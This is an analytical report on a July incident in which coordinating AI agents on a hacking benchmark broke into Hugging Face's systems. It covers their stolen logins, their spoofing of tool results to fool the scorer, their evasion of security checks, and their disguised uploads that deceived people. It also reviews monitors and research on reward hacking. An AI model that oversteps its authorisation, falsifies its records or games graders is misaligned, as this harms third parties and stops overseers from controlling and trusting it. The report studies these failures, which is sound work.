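PHASEONE[big] introduced itself on the board at about 08:29 on 9 July and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer, with its larger budget, could take over the research, so it posted its findings as a compressed file. PHASEONE[big] learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already studied one important piece of source code, so PHASEONE[big] did not need to study it too.

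The agent soon began to divide up the work. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", it reasoned. At 09:41 it suggested how to split one project with another agent. It had handed out 31 assignments by about 13:00 and eventually sent hundreds.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July. By then it had become less active, and other coordinators, such as JAN183411 and LILY, were organising the attack on Hugging Face. These percentages are rough because the investigators had to combine two ways of counting assignments.

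Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received. For example, PHASEONE[big] read about the first trip-wires, the scripts that agents left behind to report on the scorer after they submitted. It put 33340B and OUR50414, and later 36861, in charge of developing them. These agents looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets and were willing to submit with a script in place. Early on 11 July, they found URI23816B. Several agents helped it with the script that revealed part of the scorer's command.

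In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%, and even 15% would be well over a hundred agents.

PHASEONE[big] had no way to force other agents to obey, and many chose their own work from what they read on the board. Of 100 agents sampled from the hour when most agents joined the Hugging Face attack, only 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades of help, such as an offer to look after another agent's modified target in return for the same favour. They did not notice agents trying to benefit from the shared work while leaving it to others.

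### Asking an agent to sacrifice its run

Some experiments, which Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, could ruin an agent's own chance of passing its task. Recruiters for these experiments mostly looked for agents with little budget left, but also pressed "poisoned" agents, which already expected to be disqualified.

A poisoned agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in one of these experiments. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours.

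At 09:42 an agent called ARVO36861B pressed KAM1196A to go ahead. It argued that KAM1196A had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, whereas the "oracle saves hundreds". "Oracle" apparently meant the information the test would produce. ARVO36861B asked KAM1196A to "please honor commit".

KAM1196A was reluctant because the decision was irreversible and its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget. But it thought fairness required it to keep its promise. It also reasoned that the result would be valuable to many agents, while its own run was worth less because it had seen the flag. It concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice... We'll honor."

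ARVO36861B was wrong that KAM1196A had nothing to lose. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the computed flag, so KAM1196A could still have passed. ARVO36861B asked it to submit a wrong flag instead, and if KAM1196A did, it gave up a pass.

The agent stated its decision, but Wijk and colleagues have no evidence that it followed through, and nobody else has confirmed that it did. They also pieced together the recruiter's message from two fragments after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the original.

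The purpose of the experiment is also unclear. Wijk and colleagues describe it as an attempt to crash KAM1196A's target to see whether an easier version would load in its place. But the recruiter asked for a final submission with a wrong flag, which sounds more like a test of the scorer. PHASEONE[big] had put agent 36861 in charge of such tests, and the recruiter may have been 36861.

The recruiter's message has a time but no date. KAM1196A was still running on the morning of 11 July, when it found a new way to fake tool calls. If the exchange happened on 10 July, the agent either changed its mind or survived the experiment.

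Other agents faced similar requests. One had permission to crash its target only if it accepted "permadeath", and decided to do it. EARLY[big] still had a very large budget when others urged it to submit at once for an experiment. It worried about giving up its chance but eventually agreed, because it thought its prospects might already be close to zero. The investigators found this case late and do not know how it ended. Agent 49903, by contrast, put its own score first and deleted its trip-wire.

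### Ignored holds, false theories and lost runs

The board's rules worked only if agents chose to follow them. One agent complained in its reasoning that many others were violating a HOLD, but still decided to respect it. Another announced a risky plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. A third found that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD, so a job it had scheduled would run the wrong program. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and rushed to restore its own version.

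Agents also acted on poor theories about container resets, which they hoped to use to load easier targets or erase evidence from their transcripts. After the first report of a reset, early on 9 July, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. They dropped that theory when others reported resets with plenty of memory free. An agent called OUR057A then decided that the resets followed a schedule, predicted another wave for about 20:20, and told the team working on targets to prepare. Other agents soon pointed out that it was wrong. Later, ARC23991NEW made a similar prediction from the gap between two large waves and persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but no resets came at the predicted time.

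Eventually an agent called NEWSIG took a more careful approach. Its script posted a regular signal to the board, so that a gap would show when a reset had happened. The signal stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents learned a minor detail about resets from this, but did not check closely. Many agents stopped for good at around 01:30 that morning, so the signal may have stopped for some reason other than a reset.

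Some experiments ended an agent's run. On 9 July, agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to try to trigger a reset, although the attempt might crash 53927 permanently. Agent 53927 agreed and announced the test but never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed growing worry, then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

That evening, several agents went silent while testing a way to tamper with the results of tool calls, and ARVO66040 told the others to stop. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before its warning, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This suggests that the tests crashed some of them, but the investigators did not confirm the cause.

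### Did the group achieve more than one agent could?

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. Their examples include the modified targets, the trip-wires, the tools for faking tool calls and the shared routes to the internet.

The trip-wires are the best evidence for this claim. A lone agent could not have used them, because another agent had to be running to receive the report. Experiments that crashed an agent, such as 53927's, were also useful only because other agents were watching the board and could learn from the failure.

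The case is weaker for the other milestones, because a large number of agents will make more discoveries than one agent even if they never communicate. Suppose that each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain weakness by itself. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds it is:

1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

So without a message board, at least one agent would almost certainly find the weakness, but on average only six would know about it. The board's clearest advantage was that one agent's discovery could quickly reach hundreds of others. After an agent posted instructions for reading files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

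It is harder to tell whether the larger projects were worth the effort. The agents had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted them. The most useful discovery for passing the test, the method of computing flags, came before PHASEONE[big] arrived. The later projects to deceive the imagined judge were unnecessary, and some agents lost their runs because of them.

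Researchers could measure what teamwork added by giving the same tasks and total budget to one long-running agent, to many isolated agents, and to many agents with a message board. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of communication from the effect of having many agents. Wijk and colleagues had no such comparison and could not run one without access to the internal research model.

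## What the agents knew and what they tried to hide

*Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, an early commentary on the attack, urged OpenAI to release the models' reasoning so that outsiders could see whether the models had recognised their actions as illegal. In the passages that came out in August, many agents wrote that they were doing something outside their task, but very few stopped because of it. They wrote mostly about scope, permission and ethics rather than the law.

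### Agents knew the attack was outside their task

The instructions clearly allowed agents to attack only one target program, through one flaw. One agent wrote about Hugging Face's systems, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI quotes another agent that was using a leaked login to attack Hugging Face. The agent called this "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

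To see how common such remarks were, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that had decided that attacking Hugging Face or cheating in some other way was part of the task.

Samples this small can miss a sizeable minority. If none of 30 randomly chosen agents held a view, up to about 10% of all agents could still have held it, at the 95% confidence level. With a sample of 10, the limit is about 26%. Some agents may therefore have thought the attack was allowed. Others may never have considered whether it was, and Wijk and colleagues do not report how many did.

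The message board may also have confused some agents about what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Some certainly treated the board's rules as if they settled what was permitted. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that nobody had posted a HOLD on them and that the board did not forbid using them outside Hugging Face. It apparently took this as permission to find out what the credentials gave access to.

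### Doubts rarely changed what agents did

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It had worked out that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to reach hidden records of other runs, and it judged this to be malicious.

Other agents ruled out some actions but kept attacking. One had a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided that doing so was outside its task and ethically too risky, and as far as Wijk and colleagues know, it never did. But it continued to explore the company's systems with stolen logins.

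In another case, an agent found email credentials in the sandbox that agents had taken over at Modal. It considered politely emailing the owner of a non-public dataset to explain its research and ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), so it asked the board for "CONSENT_or_VETO". Agent 38148c vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed.

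38148c defended ethical limits by objecting to the email, but it also found the first working logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Even while reasoning about the veto, it planned to advise the other agent to get data through Hugging Face directly. Wijk and colleagues do not date the exchange, so 38148c may not yet have broken into the servers when it objected.

More often, agents stated an objection and then set it aside. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

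OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the attack to general readers, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. That would be under 2% of the roughly 1,200 agents, but the site worked from public material, so the count is a minimum and does not show how common such doubts were. Wijk and colleagues did not look for ethical doubts in any of their twelve full sweeps. They judged that such doubts very rarely limited what agents did,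 which is consistent with how quickly more than 90% of the established agents on the board joined the attack, but they did not measure how often an agent had doubts and stopped.

### No agent warned a human

The evidence about warnings is better because Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for any agent that tried, or considered trying, to alert a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by agents. They found ten possible cases, some of which were false alarms. In the remaining three to six, an agent briefly considered sending a warning but never did.

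That is less than 0.5% of the transcripts. The sweep may have missed some cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered a warning.

An analysis agent picked out three main reasons why these agents did not go further:

- **It was not their job.** One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials, then decided that this was not its task.
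- **They saw nobody to tell.** An agent that came across evidence of a serious breach at Hugging Face reasoned, "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." Another was confident that someone was misusing a third party's data and thought it should stop, but concluded that it had no way to report this.
- **They told the board instead.** After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent called on the other agents for urgent containment.

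The second reason is partly understandable, since no user was waiting for a reply, as one would be in an ordinary chat. But many agents had internet access, and some were already asking dataset owners for permission to read their data. They could have used the same routes to warn someone. Wijk and colleagues report that agents did not look for a way to report what they had seen, even when they remarked that they lacked one.

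Some transcripts lack their endings, so the sweep could have missed warnings in agents' last actions. It is unlikely to have missed many, because agents that planned to warn someone would probably have mentioned it earlier in their reasoning.

### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, automated security checks and, much less often, people. The evidence is not equally strong for all three.

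| Target | How often agents reasoned about it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The automated scorer | Often and explicitly | Strong: a sweep of all the transcripts, many plain statements, and successful tests |
| Automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Very often, according to an analysis agent | Fairly strong that it happened, weaker on how often: the published examples come from the older set of 285 transcripts |
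| Human beings | Rarely, and in weak forms | Moderate: a sweep of all the transcripts, but by a model that tended to excuse the agents |

#### The scorer

Agents were open about wanting to mislead the judge they imagined. One considered writing a false record of its run that showed "only actual exploit" and left out the computed flag. It reasoned that "our fake could be detailed enough". By about 13:00 on 9 July, the coordinator PHASEONE[big] had devoted 9 of its first 31 assignments to tampering with tool calls. OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about such attempts.

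Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, the agent was trying to trick the scorer, not a person. One agent asked itself whether it would be ethical to remove an earlier look at the flag from its transcript, and added that someone or something would probably detect the change.

#### Security checks

Agents mostly tried to get around a security check when it blocked their next step. When Hugging Face's scanner rejected an upload because it contained a database password, an agent planned to disguise the password. Another found that Hugging Face was blocking its connections and looked for ones that would appear to come from a home user. Agents also faked signals that OpenAI's systems used to check whether a machine was working properly.

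Wijk and colleagues call these efforts "fairly myopic". They saw no long-term plan to stay hidden, though they are not confident their search would have found one.

#### People

The strongest examples of agents deceiving people involved Hugging Face. The agent that proposed a malicious change to the company's private code titled it "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine check of the automatic tests. Another agent uploaded a malicious settings file labeled "standalone metadata test". A third chose the more established-looking of two stolen accounts to request access to a dataset, because the dataset's owner was more likely to approve it.

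There is also one hint of an agent hiding a discovery from people. The agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the records it wanted, "to avoid swarm and service patch". It seems to have feared that too many agents would use the method and someone would then fix the flaw.

OpenAI likewise reports "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", though the two findings are not independent.

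The finding also covers only what agents wrote about their aims, and people could be deceived even when an agent was thinking only about a machine. If a dataset's owner approved a request from a stolen account, the agent had misled that owner, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, so a convincing fake break-in would have misled the staff who used the result, even if the agent had meant to fool only the scorer.

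### What agents could falsify in their transcripts

Wijk and colleagues call the faking of tool calls "spoofing". At least a dozen agents helped to develop it, and nearly a hundred repeated their results. What they could falsify grew in three steps:

1. On the afternoon of 9 July, GSTX[big] announced that it could add false text in front of a command's real result. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had altered tool calls in their own transcripts.
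2. At around 02:00 on 11 July, an agent called LLDPC756D found a way to hide the real result as well.
3. At around 08:30 that morning, DAVJUL7 managed to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran.

The tests were easy to recognise. In one, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the result reads "SPOOFTEST" and came back at once. In another, an agent appeared to run a command that created a file. The transcript shows a result, but the file did not exist.

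At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain small tests like these. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had falsified a long series of actions or used the method to fake a complete break-in. An agent called DUPB asked whether it could do so, and GSTX[big] replied that it could but advised against trying yet. A failed attempt might have shown DUPB the computed flag and "poisoned" it. Other agents were unsure whether a faked break-in would convince the scorer.

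Agents could falsify only what came after they set up spoofing, and the steps they took to set it up appear in their transcripts. They also could not use spoofing to read a result in secret, because any result an agent saw appeared in its transcript.

Many agents tried to alter the record of what they had done by editing or deleting log files that they could reach on their own machines. This had no effect on the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The agents usually guessed that their changes would not affect the original record. One that had just poisoned itself decided to delete some files anyway, reasoning that the scorer would probably still see the original record "but perhaps deletion helps".

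Some agents hoped to erase recent entries by causing a container reset, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent succeeded by 13 July. They did find weak, indirect evidence that agents' tests of the spoofing tools caused some resets, so agents may have erased parts of the record by accident.

### How far to trust the altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues could not have spotted a perfect fake, but they doubt that there were many. They would expect to have seen some attempts more sophisticated than printing "SPOOFTEST" but short of hiding all signs of tampering. Agents also tended to announce their successes on the board. These are good reasons, but Wijk and colleagues did not search the board thoroughly for messages about more ambitious tampering.

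Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's server logs confirm many of the main steps of the attack, and the agents did not change either when they tampered with their own transcripts. An agent's account of what it did on its own machine is much harder to check. If a transcript shows a successful test there after the agent had set up a spoof, the result could be false.

An altered transcript still shows what the agent read, because the agent saw the same false results that appear in the record. Spoofing therefore weakens evidence about what happened on a machine more than it weakens evidence about what an agent believed when it chose its next step.

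*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a commentary that treats the attack mainly as an engineering failure, argues that agents should not be able to rewrite the records of their own actions. It recommends that a separate system record those actions in a log that only allows new entries. The July transcripts show why both measures are necessary. The agents apparently could not rewrite old entries, but they could interfere with the system that reported new results, and a log that only allows new entries will still store any false results it receives.

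#### Why the reasoning seems genuine

Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that planned to alter their chain of thought to fool the scorer. They found none, even though the agents expected a judge to read their transcripts and their reasoning was full of plans to cheat. One agent asked itself, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." It seems to have assumed that the judge would see its actions but not its thoughts.

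Wijk and colleagues are not sure where this assumption came from. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, and the models may have known this or learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. The agents may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how such scorers work.

The agents' method also gave them no obvious way to alter their reasoning afterwards. They interfered with the part of the system that ran commands and returned results, but the model itself writes the reasoning. A model could still write misleading reasoning in the first place, and the sweep might miss this because a model that was careful about what it wrote would be unlikely to mention it. But an agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to have written in detail about faking its record, so the reasoning is most believable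 where it is incriminating and less so where it makes an agent look good.

#### Do METR and OpenAI contradict each other?

OpenAI writes in its technical report that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained results that agents had altered. They had not seen OpenAI's report before both reports came out, though OpenAI had seen their drafts.

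The two statements are compatible if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record that the agents could not influence, or if OpenAI meant only that agents had not changed entries already in the log. OpenAI gives neither explanation. Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like the ones they had. If so, the statements conflict, because at least 96 of those transcripts contained false results.

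OpenAI's sentence therefore seems too broad without further explanation. The spoof probably had little practical effect in July. The scorer checked only the flag, so a false result elsewhere in the transcript could not have changed the score. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would still have found them discussing the spoof, though one that looked only at commands and results would have been easier to fool.

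### Does written reasoning show knowledge or intent?

The simplest reading is that the agents knew what they were doing. Without being asked, they distinguished between the server they were allowed to attack and the company they were not. Their written reasoning also seems to have sometimes helped determine what they did. The agent that worried about social engineering asked for a decision instead of sending the email, and agents that feared becoming poisoned avoided looking at their flags. On this reading, agents that wrote that the attack was unauthorised and then continued chose to continue, whether or not they consciously experienced the choice.

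A more cautious reading is that a model's sentence about ethics may have little to do with what it does next. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often ask whether something is right before they do it, and a model can repeat that question out of habit. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, which fits this reading but also fits an agent that understood the objection and cared more about passing.

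An agent might have acted in a way that deceived people without writing about deception, or understood its instructions without ever mentioning scope. The published passages are a small selection, and several of the most important, including the refusal to join the attack and the reasoning behind the email veto, are available only in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase.

The evidence favors the view that agents knew Hugging Face was off limits. Several stated the limit correctly and applied it to what they were doing. The evidence that they intended harm is much weaker. Most of the reasoning concerns passing the test or helping other agents, and some agents avoided damage they could have caused.

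Researchers could test how much the stated doubts affected what the agents did by restarting copies of an agent from the point where it expressed one. They could remove the statement from some copies, strengthen it in others, and compare what the copies did. For most of the attackers, this would require access to the locked research model.

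## Why the models behaved this way

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own records. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past test and training runs for the kinds of behaviour it had seen in July. It also ran new tests to see whether its usual safeguards would have made a difference.

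The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. Agents built a message board in May. OpenAI replaced the server in July, and agents built another message board the day after testing resumed.

### Impossible tasks

The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Suppose agents discussed *N* tasks in total. Then 0.93*N* of them were among the 198 unsolved tasks, and 0.07*N* were among the 700 that some model had solved. Dividing one rate by the other gives:

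(0.93*N* ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07*N* ÷ 700) ≈ 47

So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. Even if agents discussed every unsolved task, they discussed only about 15 of the 700 solved ones.

Part of this difference is probably because agents with impossible tasks keep running, which gives them longer to find the board than agents that solve their task, submit the flag and stop. OpenAI also does not say whether it launched equal numbers of agents on each task.

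The unsolved tasks are not exactly the same as the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues report that the developers estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. That is roughly 270 to 360 tasks, about 70 to 160 more than OpenAI's count of 198. If the remaining 7% of the board's discussion included impossible tasks that agents had passed by another route, then even more of the discussion was about impossible tasks than OpenAI's figure suggests. But a few of the 198 may just be very hard.

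The subject of the tasks also helped lead agents to Artifactory, the package server. ExploitGym uses flaws in published software, so stuck agents often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking for instructions online. Both ideas led them to the server, where they could notice other agents.

But most agents with impossible tasks never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. About 1,200 agents used the board, so more than 70% of those 4,400 did not.

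### Persistence and time

OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its customers get. Agents with higher limits were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI also found that its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more clearly forbidden methods as they went on.

The company had trained the internal research model to be persistent, and it sees this as part of the explanation. However, agents with more time would have joined more often even if they were no more willing to break the rules. Suppose that in every hour of work, an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board and joining in. The chance that it joins at some point is:

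- in a two-hour run, 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%
- in a three-day run, 1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare how often agents joined per hour of work. OpenAI observed that agents' methods got worse during a run, which suggests that time was not the whole explanation, since an agent that has tried every permitted approach has only forbidden ones left.

OpenAI describes only the research model as trained to be highly persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so that training was probably not necessary for an agent to take part. About 95% of the attackers were agents running the research model. This does not show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say how many agents of each model were running.

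### How training rewarded shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that the developers did not want. OpenAI found an example in the training of the models involved in the attack:

1. An agent had to recreate a software library, a collection of reusable code, without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs.
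2. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where OpenAI kept the original. This gave it access to the code.
3. It copied the code into its answer.
4. The copy earned a reward.
5. Training then adjusted the model so that it was more likely to do the same kind of thing again.

The last step can turn a rare trick into a habit. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a task. Cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its average reward. After one round, the share of attempts that cheat is:

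(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8%

Three more rounds raise it to 20%, then 56%, then 86%. Real training changes a model much more gradually and uses many different tasks, but it has the same effect. The effect is strongest when a task is impossible, because then only cheating can be rewarded.

OpenAI found tasks like this in training. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set that time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but cannot find them all, because its training runs are so large and the systems they use sometimes fail.

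#### Habits that nobody rewarded directly

OpenAI says it has since patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But rewarding a shortcut may also strengthen a more general habit, such as searching the surrounding system for weaknesses, which could outlast the repair of any one task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

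change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness ÷ average fitness

In training, "fitness" is how strongly an update favours an attempt. The covariance is positive when updates tend to favour attempts that show the trait. In the cheating example above, fitness is the reward. Dividing the covariance, about 0.0079, by the average reward, 0.208, gives a rise in cheating of 3.8 percentage points, from 1% to 4.8%.

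One experiment in the paper used a very simple artificial model whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. The experimenters added a second trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread during training when they made it more common in good actions, and declined when they made it more common in bad ones. Probing for weaknesses could spread in the same way if successful attempts often include it, though no one has shown this for the models in the attack.

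#### What increased before July

OpenAI looked for several kinds of misbehaviour in the training runs that led to the attack.

| Behaviour | Trend during training |
|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | Rose. The vast majority involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code |
| Probing or exploiting the surrounding system | Rose over part of one training run |
| Unauthorised communication between agents, all kinds | Stayed about level in one training run |
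| More serious unauthorised communication, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share | Rose sharply in the same run |

The last two rows are compatible if the serious cases were a small part of the total. For example, a rise from 1 in 1,000 messages to 10 in 1,000 would be a tenfold increase but would barely change the overall count, so anyone monitoring only the total would miss it. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they were few.

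OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of legitimate teamwork. It trains its models to use a tool that lets one agent start a few helpers, divide work among them and exchange messages. In rare cases, agents in training also communicated when this tool was switched off. They first left notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, concluded they were not alone, and sometimes began using the same place to collaborate. In an invented but typical example from OpenAI, an agent hides a message in a web address, offering its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19. Training rewarded some of this behavior, so the models probably already had the idea of a message board when they reached ExploitGym.

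This is good evidence that the habits existed and were growing before July, but weaker evidence of how much each one contributed to the attack. A model usually becomes more capable during training, so it may find more shortcuts simply because it is better at finding them. Training a comparable model without the faulty rewards would have helped separate their effect from that of greater capability, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

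#### What outsiders could not check

Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this training evidence, because it was outside the scope of their agreement with OpenAI. Some of the OpenAI researchers they interviewed made comments that fit the company's account. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed requests on the board. But the investigators could not look into this, and OpenAI's staff are not an independent source on its training.

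### Tests after the attack

OpenAI used three follow-up tests to argue that the safeguards it gives customers, or has since added to its research, would have prevented or exposed the attack.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production instructions and software | Agents on ExploitGym with the set-up that customers use, and agents with the shorter, more general instructions used for research models | Attacks on systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 |
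| Automated review of actions | A reviewing model's verdicts on recorded runs from the attack, and what happened in July without a reviewer | The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | The current monitoring system, and what happened in July without monitoring of these runs | An alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face |

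#### Production instructions

The first test is the most informative because agents ran under different conditions. OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In July, the agents' instructions said that any route except the specified flaw would fail. A model trained to get high scores could easily treat that as another obstacle to get around, so a direct instruction to stay within bounds plausibly works better.

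But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and leaves out important details. It attributes the drop to the ChatGPT software in one part of its report and to the Codex software in another. It changed the instructions and the software together, so readers can't tell which change mattered. It does not give the original rate, the number of runs, or the model it tested. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model on 25 July, so the test may well have used a different model.

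A hundredfold drop might also be too small in a test of this size. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the way into Hugging Face's servers.

#### Automated review

In Codex's automated review, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out. It can block the action or ask the user to decide. OpenAI applied this system to recordings from July, but recorded agents cannot react to being blocked. The real agents often looked for a way around security checks that blocked them. By the morning of 11 July, one agent could also make its transcript show a harmless command while it ran a different one. A reviewer that saw only the harmless command might have approved it.

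OpenAI also does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. This matters on ExploitGym, where the agent's job is to attack its assigned target. A reviewer that flagged nearly every attack would catch most of the dangerous actions but make the test impossible to run.

#### Monitoring

If OpenAI counts the break-in from the first theft of files from Hugging Face's servers, at about 04:40 on 11 July, its monitoring system would have raised the alarm by early on 10 July. The alarm would have come several hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins, so staff who acted on it immediately could have prevented the whole attack on Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for this system either, and people who receive many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

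All three safeguards may look better in hindsight than they are, because a system that recognises the July attack may still miss one that looks different. A fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the system's designers had not seen, let the agents respond when they were blocked, and count the false alarms.

### Were the agents seeking reward?

Some research on this question avoids the problem of hindsight. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, researchers from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research published a study of how training affects a model's aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader (the process that scores its work) rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model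 can cheat out of habit without thinking about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Putting this information in a prompt would have been less reliable because the models might have recognised that they were being tested.

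Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and found that it could not finish its task without the tool. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise. They used saved versions from early and late in a training run of o3, an older OpenAI model, before any safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these results:

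| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. A second honesty test gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to other conflicts, for example between users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little, so the models probably had not just become more obedient to everyone.

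To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose aims they already knew. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack sided with the grader much more than the unmodified version did. On one coding habit, the average difference was 33 points for the unmodified version and 86 for the trained one.

#### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trick that works on one task earns a reward only on that task, but working out what the grader wants can help on almost all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first. In the model, each time the starting probability of reward-seeking falls tenfold, the variety of tasks needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

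In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The paper introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. It also predicts that, with the same computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. OpenAI could in principle use this method to work out which training tasks had encouraged agents to probe their surroundings or leave each other notes, but the theory alone is not enough to identify those tasks.

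#### How well this fits the July agents

Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they studied. They did not test either of the models from the attack, but they cite earlier testing by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. This result is evidence of how often Sol cheated, but only indirect evidence of why it did.

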